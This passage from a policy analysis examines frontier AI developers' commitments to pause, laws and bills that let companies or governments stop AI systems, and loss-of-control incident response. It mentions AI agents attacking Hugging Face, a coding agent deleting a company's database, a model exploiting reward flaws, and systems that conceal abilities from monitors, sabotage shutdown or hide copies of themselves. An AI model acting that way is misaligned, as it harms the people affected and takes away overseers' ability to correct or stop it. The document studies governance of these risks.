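|---|---|---|
| No competitor will soon have such a model | Delay development and deployment as needed | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or the loss of Anthropic's lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has strong safety measures | Delay as needed | Protections that match or exceed the competitors' |
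| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying | No delay required |
| A competitor with weak safeguards has such a model, or soon will | No specific commitment | Anthropic's judgement |

The first two rows also require clear or strong evidence about competitors, which Anthropic accepts it will often lack. In cases the policy doesn't cover, the company says it would "strongly consider" pausing.

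The last row is the most worrying because a company is most tempted to cut corners when racing a careless competitor. The restart condition in the first row is odd because Anthropic may resume work when a competitor has caught up, even if its own model is no safer than when the delay began.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. If their case depends heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, must also approve it. Outside experts review some of the company's risk reports but cannot order a pause.

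### How the promise to pause changed

Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, was stricter. It required the company to temporarily pause training more powerful models if its safety procedures could not keep up, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. If even temporary measures could not make a deployed model safe enough, Anthropic would replace it with a less capable one until the required safeguards were ready. However, the company might lower its requirements if a competitor passed the same threshold without equivalent protections.

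In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet. In April, it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, but this clarification does not commit it to pausing.

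In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now consider such promises worthless. The timing supports at least part of this criticism, because Anthropic gave up its duty to stop over a conflict with competitors that it expected but had not yet faced, so the promise was never tested in the situation where it was most needed.

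Anthropic has still paused voluntarily. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks, extendable if the company's safety and security work had not progressed enough by January. Reports differ on what was delayed. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes a delay to a model's public release, while Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, describes a delay to training the next generation. Amodei also described holding back new models until Anthropic had improved its misuse classifiers, and limiting employees' use of one model.

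Amodei said no incident had triggered the delay. Anthropic chose when to pause, how long to pause and what would count as enough progress. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, which suggests investors did not regard the delay as very costly, although one morning's trading is weak evidence.

### What OpenAI commits to

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It sets two thresholds for each.

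- **High.** OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before it releases the model.
- **Critical.** OpenAI also needs safeguards while it develops the model, and must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard.

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process and can reverse decisions. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

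The original 2023 framework let OpenAI deploy a model only if the remaining risk, after safeguards, was medium or lower. Under the 2025 version, the test is whether the safeguards are sufficient. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that this is a weak commitment because OpenAI does not specify how confident it must be that the safeguards will work.

OpenAI had to apply the Critical threshold in August 2026, when after a few days of tests on an upcoming model, Astra, it could no longer rule out Critical cyber capabilities (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI tightened its security controls and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them.

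This pause was narrower than the one the framework requires when a model has reached the Critical level, which halts all further development until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard. OpenAI did not explain whether it regarded the new controls as that standard or thought that "cannot rule out" fell short of the trigger. A rule on stopping should therefore specify what happens when tests are inconclusive, since that is likely to be the usual situation near a threshold.

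### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Google DeepMind has weakened its wording on pausing. Under its May 2024 Frontier Safety Framework, if a model set off a warning before safeguards were ready, the company would put development or deployment on hold or take other steps, such as more precise testing. By February 2025, the framework said only that the company's response plan "may" involve a hold. The company also wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

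Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the company can release a model that has reached a critical capability level only after an internal governance body accepts a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. The company also extended this review to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research, which makes sense because such a model could do harm before it was released.

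Meta's framework of February 2025 called for stopping development if a model would uniquely enable a catastrophic outcome and Meta could not mitigate the risk. Because of the word "uniquely", a model does not meet the condition if competitors' models or other available tools already make the same attack possible. Under Microsoft's simpler framework, published the same month, the company would pause development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently mitigate, until mitigation methods were adequate.

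xAI's framework, as published in 2025, dealt most directly with a running system. If letting a system continue would "materially and unjustifiably" raise the likelihood of a catastrophic event, one of xAI's listed responses was to shut it down completely until it had a more targeted solution.

### How a capability threshold resembles a recovery margin

All these frameworks rest on the idea that safeguards should be ready before a dangerous capability arrives. This gives a developer something like a recovery margin:

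margin = time until the dangerous capability arrives − time needed to prepare safeguards

Suppose a company expects a dangerous capability in six months and needs four months to prepare, which leaves a margin of two months. If AI speeds up research so that the capability will arrive in three months, the margin becomes minus one month, and the company must delay the model by at least a month.

In its first policy, Anthropic tried to quantify its safety margin. It intended its tests to flag a model while the model was still a sixfold increase in effective computing power away from becoming dangerous, and it planned to test again after each fourfold increase. A model that only just passed one test would therefore still be a 1.5-fold increase away from the danger level at the next.

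Anthropic dropped its fixed sixfold buffer in October 2024 because the science of testing was not mature enough to predict how large the buffer should be. It also found that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer.

The comparison with a recovery margin also fails because a developer can give itself more time by pausing training, whereas the storage service will erase the deleted contract at 2.30 whatever the company does. But a pause does not stop competitors from continuing, which is why the AI companies want exceptions.

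A developer may also run out of margin before it realizes it. OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra within days. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for AI research, but warned that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like.

Companies can move their thresholds too. Anthropic revised its definition of the AI research threshold in April and again in July 2026. Under the July version, a model does not meet the threshold's pace test if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down enough to keep overall progress steady. Anthropic explains that the threshold should detect the start of runaway self-improvement. That aim is defensible, but the revised test may give a late warning because people may recognise a change in pace only once it is under way.

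A developer whose model crosses a capability threshold may still have reliable ways to prevent harm, unlike an operator with no recovery margin left. For example, a model that could help someone build a weapon may be safe if it is well secured. A capability threshold is therefore a better trigger for delaying a release than for an emergency stop.

### Halting a model that is already running

Perez goes too far in finding that no frontier developer's framework provides for halting a model that is already running. xAI's 2025 framework described a complete shutdown, and Anthropic's policy had a procedure for withdrawing a deployed model until the February 2026 rewrite. Microsoft's promise to pause deployment could also cover a model in use, although Microsoft did not specify this.

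The finding does fit Anthropic's current policy, which mentions delaying or pausing deployment but sets no condition for withdrawing a model from users. Anthropic reviews its deployed models in risk reports every three to six months, which is far too slow for an agent that can destroy a company's backups in 300 seconds. Even xAI's shutdown clause depended on a judgement about catastrophe and set no measured limit or deadline. None of these provisions would have required anyone to stop the agent that deleted PocketOS's database.

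Companies do stop running systems under rules outside their safety frameworks. OpenAI has an internal 30-minute rule for the most serious alerts, and its monitors for Astra trigger a security response that can interrupt high-risk activity. Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026 because of a government order, not its own policy. Developers therefore have ways to stop their models despite the gap in the frameworks, but outsiders often cannot tell when a developer would use them. Anthropic has promised to publish every change to its scaling policy, but a company can usually change an internal operating rule without telling anyone.

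### From the employees' statement to Amodei's proposal

By July 2026, many AI company employees were arguing that voluntary pauses were not enough. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warned that automated research could make AI advance faster than people could understand or control it. Every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that would make a pause possible, but they did not demand an immediate one.

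The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Another signatory, Micah Carroll of OpenAI, feared that competition would keep shrinking "margins for error". John Schulman of Thinking Machines, who also signed, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), a plan published in September, argued that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones, but that two things had since changed. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown how a misaligned group might behave. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions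 of dollars in damage.

The plan has three parts:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of its employees, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where competition law might stand in the way.
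- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including ways to verify compliance.

Perez describes the coordinated limits as capability checkpoints. Huamani (2026) reports in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the proposal the same day, and that OpenAI also committed to embedded evaluators. Anthropic has since brought in evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture.

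Under the current frameworks, outsiders mostly have to trust a company's account of itself. Embedded evaluators would address that weakness. Under the plan, they could find and report that a company had broken its own rule on pausing, but they would have no power to halt the work.

In November, Amodei also proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. This is an enforced delay, like the hour the payment agent's transfers spend in a queue. Whether 14 days is enough depends on how long the checks take. Outside investigators published their findings on the Hugging Face attack 36 days after OpenAI disclosed it, and an inquiry of that length would fit within 60 days but not 14.

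Amodei also compared limits on the computing power available for AI research with pauses that last until a company has developed suitable safeguards. CyberScoop reports that he prefers the pauses because they reward companies for making their models safer. Such pauses also have a clear condition for restarting, whereas a limit on computing power slows safe and unsafe projects alike.

### Why companies want to keep their discretion

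Competition is the companies' main reason for deciding for themselves whether to stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects a complete halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. He argues that a careful company at the frontier can lead others to adopt better practices, for example by attracting recruits who care about safety.

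Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that leading the field also pushes competitors to speed up, and that leading is not worth this effect if even the best company's safeguards are inadequate. Amodei concedes that leading accelerates the field and that a company can influence others without leading, though less strongly.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when its chief executive proposed slowing down. A slowdown could protect the leader's position, which is a reason to have someone else set the terms but does not make the proposal wrong. Anthropic's own policy recommends that third parties ultimately judge whether developers' safety arguments are good enough.

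Developers also want flexibility because they cannot predict which tests and safeguards future models will need. Anthropic found that fixed lists of controls became too rigid, and nobody could justify the number it set for the buffer it later abandoned. But a company can leave the choice of tests open and still commit in advance to who decides, how quickly, and what happens if the results are unclear.

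Competition is a much stronger reason not to pause training than not to stop a particular agent. A company that delays a new model for a year may lose its lead to a less careful competitor, but if it halts one malfunctioning agent for an hour, it loses an hour of that agent's work and its competitors gain almost nothing. Withdrawing a model from every customer falls somewhere in between. The exceptions developers have written to account for competitors therefore give little reason to avoid a firm rule on stopping individual agents.

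## What do laws and bills require?

A company can rewrite its own safety framework, but it cannot rewrite a law. A law on stopping AI can do three different things:

- Require a company to be able to stop its system.
- Require the company to stop the system under certain conditions.
- Let a public authority order a stop.

A law can contain one of these without the others, and several do.

### Seven binding laws among forty instruments

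Perez surveyed 40 laws, international agreements, technical standards and company frameworks that govern AI. Only seven contain a binding rule on stopping. The other 33 either do not mention stopping or mention it without legal force.

| Law | What it requires or allows | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | A built-in stop for high-risk systems, a duty on operators to suspend use, and public powers to withdraw systems and models | Reason to think that use may present a risk, or an authority's finding |
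| South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Government agencies can require an emergency shutdown | Imminent harm to life or body |
| South Korea's Framework Act on AI (2026) | A minister can order a company to end a violation | A breach of safety duties |
| Vietnam's Law on AI (2025) | Companies must repair, suspend or recall a system, and agencies can require suspension or recall | A serious incident |
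| China's generative AI measures (2023) | Providers must stop illegal output, and regulators can suspend the service | Illegal content, then a refusal to correct it or serious circumstances |
| China's human-like AI measures (2026) | Providers must limit or stop a service, and regulators can order a stop | A major security threat, or a refusal to make corrections |
| California's AI Transparency Act (2024) | A provider must revoke a customer's licence | The customer disables the system's labelling of AI content |

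The figure of seven in forty slightly overstates the gap. The forty include thirteen American state laws on companion chatbots, which all address the same problem and do not require an operator to end a conversation. Without them, the count would be seven in twenty-seven.

But some of the seven have little to do with danger. Under the Californian law, a provider has 96 hours to revoke the licence of a customer who has altered a system so that it can no longer label its output. That customer must then stop using the system, but others can continue. The rule doesn't apply to an agent that deletes databases but still labels its output correctly.

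Only the EU Act, South Korea's older Act and Vietnam's law, out of the seven laws, deal with stopping a system in operation. The others restrict a service or a customer's right to use it. None uses an exhausted recovery margin as its trigger, though the Korean test of imminent harm comes close.

### The European Union: a button no authority can press

The EU AI Act requires the provider, the company that puts a high-risk system on the market, to build in a way to stop it. The provider must assess the necessary oversight measures before sale and explain them in the instructions for use. The operator's staff can then interrupt the system, but the Act gives public authorities no control over the stop function.

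High-risk uses include hiring, lending and running critical infrastructure. These rules normally wouldn't cover an agent that tidies a company's files, and they probably wouldn't cover the coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

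Article 26(5) requires an operator to suspend use of a system if it has reason to think the system may present a risk even when used as instructed. The operator must also inform the provider or distributor and the national authority. Because a risk is enough to trigger this duty, it can apply well before a recovery margin runs out. But Perez points out that the operator judges for itself whether a risk exists and depends on the provider for much of the information it needs.

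A recovery margin could make that judgement more precise. Suppose a hospital uses AI to decide which emergency patients to see first. During the day, a nurse needs ten minutes to find and correct a bad ranking, and patients can safely wait that long. If staff shortages raise the time to 30 minutes at night, and patients can't safely wait that long, the hospital has reason to suspend the system at night, even if no patient has yet been harmed. The Act does not require operators to make this calculation.

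Public authorities' powers take effect more slowly. A national authority can require a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules within at most 15 working days. A recall can include disabling a system that customers already use. Companies must generally report serious incidents within 15 days, but the limit is 10 days if someone has died and two days for the most widespread or disruptive incidents.

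Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to require providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind most agents, to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Act uses the word "request", but a provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Like other government powers, this one is too slow to respond to a single agent's mistake.

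A voluntary code of practice for these models comes closer to the idea of a recovery margin. Its list of systemic risks includes people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model." Companies that sign the code promise to restrict or withdraw a model whose risks are unacceptable, but each company decides what is acceptable.

The Act can also give one company the duty to stop a system when another has the ability to do it. If a bank buys a loan-scoring system and sells it to smaller lenders under its own name, the bank becomes the provider and takes on the duties that come with that role, but the original company may still run the model. That company must give the bank information and technical access, but Perez notes that the Act requires this help for showing that the system meets the rules, not for stopping it in an emergency.

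### South Korea and Vietnam: powers that depend on danger

South Korea has almost the reverse of the European arrangement. Under a 2020 provision, the head of any central government agency can require a developer, provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies". The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the government can only recommend that companies build the shutdown function, and a company that never built one might argue that its absence is good cause for not complying.

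Perez doubts that the power would work in an emergency, because so many agencies hold it and no dedicated body supports it. South Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, does not fix this. A minister can order a company to end a violation, but only after an investigation, and the law mentions emergency shutdown only in a provision to fund research on it.

Imminent harm is also a different test from an exhausted margin. Suppose an AI system at a waterworks adds too much of a chemical, and the water will reach homes in 12 hours. Flushing the pipes takes 10 hours, so staff must start within 2. An official might not consider the harm imminent until it was too late to flush the pipes. The Korean test also leaves out harm to property, so it would not cover the loss of a company's backups.

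Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, divides responsibilities more completely than any other national law, in Perez's view. After a serious incident, developers and providers must repair, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, who can also require a suspension or recall. The law thus combines a duty to stop with a public power to require stopping, but both apply only after an incident.

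The law allows earlier intervention for systems that were already running when it took effect. These systems have 12 months to comply, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance, but the authorities can request a suspension before then if they decide a system risks causing serious harm. Limiting this more preventive power to older systems is odd, since a new one can be just as dangerous.

### China and the United Kingdom

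China's rules mainly control information. Under its 2023 measures on generative AI, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop producing and transmitting it. Regulators can suspend the whole service if the provider refuses to make corrections or the circumstances are serious. This trigger concerns the content a system generates, so an agent that sends a legal but mistaken payment would not set it off.

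Newer measures, which took effect in July 2026 and cover only AI services that imitate human interaction, come closer to emergency planning. A provider must have an emergency response plan and set security requirements in advance for ending the service. If it discovers a major security threat, it must limit the service's functions or stop the service, and store the relevant records. A threat can exist before any harm occurs, so the provider may have to act while recovery is still possible, but the trigger doesn't depend on how much time is left to recover.

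Broader Chinese guidelines from May 2026 advise, but do not require, AI service providers to "establish emergency intervention mechanisms" and maintain human control.

According to Perez, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada and India had no binding AI statute as of July 2026. An authority there that wanted to stop an AI system would have to rely on other law.

### American states: reports, a veto and a chatbot pause

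California requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents, and New York will do the same when its law takes effect in January 2027. Under both laws, these incidents include some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. If an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

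Neither law gives anyone the power to stop the model. Even if a developer reported that serious harm was hours away, these laws would not specify how the recipient should respond. The recipient might have powers under other laws but might lack the expertise to use them in time.

In 2024, the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able "to promptly enact a full shutdown". The shutdown would have covered the model, its training, and every derivative the developer controlled. Some operators of large computing clusters would have needed a similar capability. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it singled out models for their size and cost without considering whether they were used in risky settings.

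SB 1047 would also have made developers describe in advance the conditions under which they would shut a model down. A developer could have chosen an exhausted recovery margin as one of those conditions, but the bill did not require this. Developers would also have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure, which most of the laws now in force do not require.

A later Californian bill, the PAUSE Act, set out a much more specific rule for companion chatbots, but it did not become law either. If a user expressed a credible crisis twice within 72 hours, the operator would have had to keep the chatbot silent until a human moderator had reviewed the conversation and decided what to do next. The bill therefore had a measurable trigger, a stop and a restart condition. Its trigger resembles a limit on recovery attempts, because the chatbot could not continue handling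 the problem alone after the second expression of crisis. However, the number of such expressions would be a crude measure of how much time a person in danger has left, and silence could harm someone in distress if the moderator took hours to arrive.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed proposal in Congress is the AI Kill Switch Act. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, according to House records. The table summarises the sponsor's copy of the bill, as prepared for the House.

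| Subject | Provision |
|---|---|
| Who must comply | Companies that run an AI system built with more than $100 million of computing, offer it to others through a hosted service or similar means, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year |
| Required controls | Stop the model from producing outputs, end users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down |
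| Who can order a stop | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence |
| Proportionality | The action must suit the nature and immediacy of the incident |
| Review | The company can ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days |
| Restart | No conditions and no time limit on the order |
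| Penalties | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions |

The Secretary would have to update the definitions of who and what the Act covers within 90 days and then every year. The initial definition might not cover a developer that publishes a model's weights for download without hosting the model, but the Secretary would have to consider how companies make weights available when revising it.

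The bill would require a company to be able to stop its system and would let a public authority order it to do so. Without an order, the company would not have to stop the system, even after seeing it cause harm, though it would have to report the incident within 15 days.

An order is possible once the Secretary determines that one of four kinds of incident has occurred:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down. (The bill's wording would also cover interference by someone else.)
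- The system acts in a way its developer or operator did not intend, and causes at least ten deaths or $100 million of economic damage.
- The system conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario. Examples include changing its own safety restrictions and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

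The second trigger is the least like a recovery margin, because it applies only after the harm is done. The other three can apply earlier, when people may be losing the ability to correct the system. If an agent blocks a shutdown order, for example, its operator can no longer count on that order when calculating the margin. But the operator may still be able to revoke the agent's credentials, so the margin is not necessarily exhausted.

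These triggers would also miss some cases in which the recovery margin is exhausted. An agent could mistakenly overwrite the last good backup before anyone intervened, even while hiding nothing, obeying every order and pursuing the goal it was given.

Another part of the bill could allow earlier action. When writing the rules on technical controls, the Secretary must consider a graduated system of measures, from throttling to shutdown, that applies when there is evidence of "a credible risk" of an incident. The measures would depend on how severe and immediate the risk was. This is the closest the bill comes to a rule based on the recovery margin, since a risk's immediacy partly reflects how much time remains. But the Secretary only has to consider such a system, and the emergency power to order a stop still applies only after an incident has occurred.

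### Would the bill have covered the events of 2026?

Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) presents the bill as a response to the attack on Hugging Face. However, the sponsor's copy is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the attack. It also excludes incidents that occur during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack began in one of OpenAI's internal tests.

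Lawyers could argue that the exclusion stopped applying when the agents reached the open internet, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. Congress could remove the doubt by ending the exclusion as soon as a system affects anyone outside the test.

The bill probably would not have covered the June order against Anthropic's models either. The government was concerned that people could get around the safeguards and use the model for cyberattacks. The bill's four triggers mostly concern a system's own unintended behaviour, and no one had shown deaths or large losses. A government that wanted to stop a model over possible misuse would still need another legal basis, such as the export controls it used in June.

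If the government ordered a stop under the bill, the order would stay in force while the company challenged it. The Secretary would have five days to answer a request for reconsideration, and silence would count as a refusal. A company that used its full 48 hours to apply could therefore wait a week from the order for an answer. That wait is reasonable if the danger is real, but the bill has no procedure for lifting the order once the company has fixed the fault. The only routes it defines for the company are requesting reconsideration and going to court.

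The bill is stronger on what happens immediately after an order. The company must preserve the model's weights and operating records, tell users where practicable how the order affects them, and confirm that it has complied. The Secretary must then verify compliance through an audit, inspection or similar review. But the bill doesn't require anyone to deal with unfinished work, such as payments still waiting at a bank.

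The penalties would matter much more to companies with less revenue. A company earning $500 million a year from its model takes in about $1.4 million a day, so a $20 million daily fine equals more than two weeks of that revenue. A company earning $50 billion takes in $20 million in about three and a half hours. For the larger company, ignoring an order could cost less than obeying it. The Attorney General could still ask a court to enforce the order, but that would take longer.

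The bill went to a House subcommittee on cybersecurity. In August, Rep. Ted Lieu argued in a statement from his office, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), that further attacks by AI agents had made the bill more urgent. Perez found that, as of early October, Congress had not enacted any federal regime for stopping AI.

### Other federal proposals

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model that a company sells in the United States. The company would decide when to use the switch, and the bill would not give the government power to order a stop. According to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Kennedy tried on 16 September to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single senator can block.

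Senator Rand Paul objected because he worried that a broad mandate would reach search engines and medical tools. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Paul proposed a committee to study the risks instead, but Kennedy rejected the proposal as a further delay. The Senate therefore did not vote on the bill's merits.

Paul's objection is a good reason to define carefully which systems a law covers. The House bill does this with thresholds for computing and revenue, but a small medical company may still build its product on a large developer's model, and that product could fail if the government ordered the model to stop. The bill also suggests that essential services move to a backup system or an earlier version of the model, which is a better answer than only exempting small companies.

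Other proposals in September 2026 dealt mainly with which models companies may build or release:

- Senate negotiators were drafting a bill with a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws.
- A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, according to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

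Like the companies' pacing proposals, neither would stop an agent that is already at work. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were also pressing for a vote on their own AI bill. But in mid-September the Kennedy, Sanders and Hawley bills had no timetable for a vote, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026).

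The White House has relied on voluntary arrangements. An executive order in June 2026 told officials to design a framework under which developers could give the government access to advanced models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get access. The order states that the section on this framework does not authorise mandatory licensing. In September, the president and the heads of several AI companies signed an accord that recommends internal controls and outside audits. Perez found nothing in it about halting a system.

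### Proposals for a coordinated halt

Several companies may have to act together to stop one agent. But Perez found that no instrument in force covers the servers, chips or power supply that an agent runs on. The power supply is also hard to cut quickly.

The EU Act sets the order in which companies must inform one another about a danger, but not the order in which they must act, and it does not require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped. In the United States, the June 2026 executive order divides AI security work among five officials and puts none of them in charge. The government stopped two AI models that month through the Commerce Department, whose secretary is not one of the five.

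Voluntary cooperation can work without a central authority. The Conficker computer worm spread around the world from November 2008, and security companies, internet registries and service providers worked together to contain it. But one participant later said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". Such a group would struggle to stop an AI agent if even one necessary company refused to help.

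Perez therefore proposes an emergency law that would let the agency overseeing a system give orders to the companies that host models, supply computing or carry an agent's requests to its tools. The agency could act when an interruption was necessary to avert serious, imminent harm. Each order would have to:

- identify the activity to stop and limit the disruption to other users;
- give reasons and expire after a short period unless the agency showed that it was still necessary;
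- state the conditions for restarting and who may certify that the company has met them.

Companies could also get a quick review. The proposal would correct two faults in the AI Kill Switch Act, which applies only after an incident and sets no conditions for restarting. It would also have required the government to explain its June order. It does not settle every objection to giving governments this power.

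The trigger still has the same weakness as the Korean one. In the waterworks example, the agency might wait until the harm was imminent and miss the last chance to flush the pipes. The law could instead allow an order when waiting longer would leave no reliable way to prevent serious harm. The agency would then need to know how long a repair takes as well as when the harm will occur.

Perez would also require an interruption plan before a system goes into use, and the plan would bind every company whose help is needed to stop the system. In the PocketOS case, such a plan could have named Railway as the company able to restore the database and specified how to reach it. Those details would not have given anyone time to intervene during the nine seconds the agent took to delete the data. To provide that time, the plan would have had to require the 48-hour undo window that Railway added afterwards.

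## Should stopping be mandatory once the margin is gone?

A mandatory stop would prevent the people running a system from choosing to continue when they can no longer rely on correcting its mistakes. The argument for this requirement begins with the premise that they gain little by delaying the stop.

### The case for a fixed duty

More evidence usually leads to a better decision, but only if it arrives in time. Suppose the agent that is mistakenly overwriting a company's backups will reach the last good copy after 300 seconds. The person on duty is 50% sure of a fault after 100 seconds and would be 95% sure after 320, but by then the last copy would have been gone for 20 seconds. Investigating for another minute may avoid a needless stop while some margin remains, but once the margin is gone, it only gives the agent more time to do damage.

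Stopping late is still worthwhile, because the agent may otherwise move on to other servers. But to prevent the first loss, the duty to stop has to begin before the margin runs out.

A needless stop can also be easier to undo than a failure to stop. An operator who halts a file agent for no good reason can restart it, but letting it run may cause a permanent loss. Much of the dispute over a mandate is about how often this difference holds. If an emergency department relies on AI to rank its patients, a needless stop could also do permanent harm, because someone could die as a result.

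Operators often gain from continuing. Perez points out that the company best placed to evaluate a system has legal, financial and reputational interests in keeping it running. Suppose each hour of operation earns a company $1,000 and has a 1% chance of causing $500,000 of damage to other people. The average damage is $5,000 an hour, so the company should stop. But if it expects to pay for only a tenth of the damage, its own average cost is $500 an hour, and it makes money by continuing. Making it liable for all the damage would correct this, unless the damage was more than it could pay or was something money can't replace.

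Companies sometimes stop voluntarily despite commercial pressure. According to Perez, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had rolled back a model's training in February, after finding that the model was exploiting flaws in how it earned rewards, and had frozen some training environments in April. It had revealed neither delay at the time, so nobody outside the company could check whether it was stopping when it should.

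When a company sets its limit in advance, nobody knows yet which deadline or customer a stop will affect. During an incident, someone always has a reason to wait a little longer. A written limit is not enough by itself. Airline crews continue most unstable approaches to landing, even though a clear rule forbids it. Either software has to enforce the limit, or someone has to be held accountable for ignoring it.

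### Costly recovery and impossible recovery

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sets out how to respond when AI systems operate outside anyone's control. If regaining control would be extremely costly, people need a plan to contain the system, remove the threat and recover. If regaining control would be impossible, only precautions taken beforehand can help.

Losing control of an AI system differs from exhausting a recovery margin. When the storage service erases the contract, the company cannot get it back, but it still controls the agent. In a loss of control, people can no longer correct the system itself. An order to halt the system works only while people can still regain control, so a rule that requires proof of lost control may apply too late for anyone to carry it out.

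Precautions can keep recovery possible, even if it is costly. Gruetzemacher suggests robots that stop working unless human-controlled equipment regularly renews their authorisation, and power stations with a physical shutdown that no cyberattack can bypass.

The right response also depends on whether an AI system is deliberately undermining human control. If agents are reacting to one another too fast for anyone to follow, breaking the connection between them may end the problem. An automatic circuit breaker, which trips at a preset limit and resets quickly, suits this kind of accident. A system that adapts to each countermeasure calls for deliberate escalation. People should keep each measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone, because the system might have hidden a copy of itself that restarts when it detects that the restrictions are easing.

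| Severity | Response to an accident | Response to deliberate resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0: no significant limits on infrastructure | Automatic kill switches, isolation, human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, AI tools that counter the rogue system |
| Class 1: significant limits on infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, separation of national networks, controls on computing | Network shutdowns, denial of computing, international action |
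| Class 2: emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure | Coordinated shutdowns in several countries | Cutting power and industrial production, despite catastrophic side effects |

The file agent and the payment agent belong in Class 0, because stopping them affects at most one data centre. Gruetzemacher would mostly keep automatic triggers out of Class 2, where a false alarm could itself cause a catastrophe.

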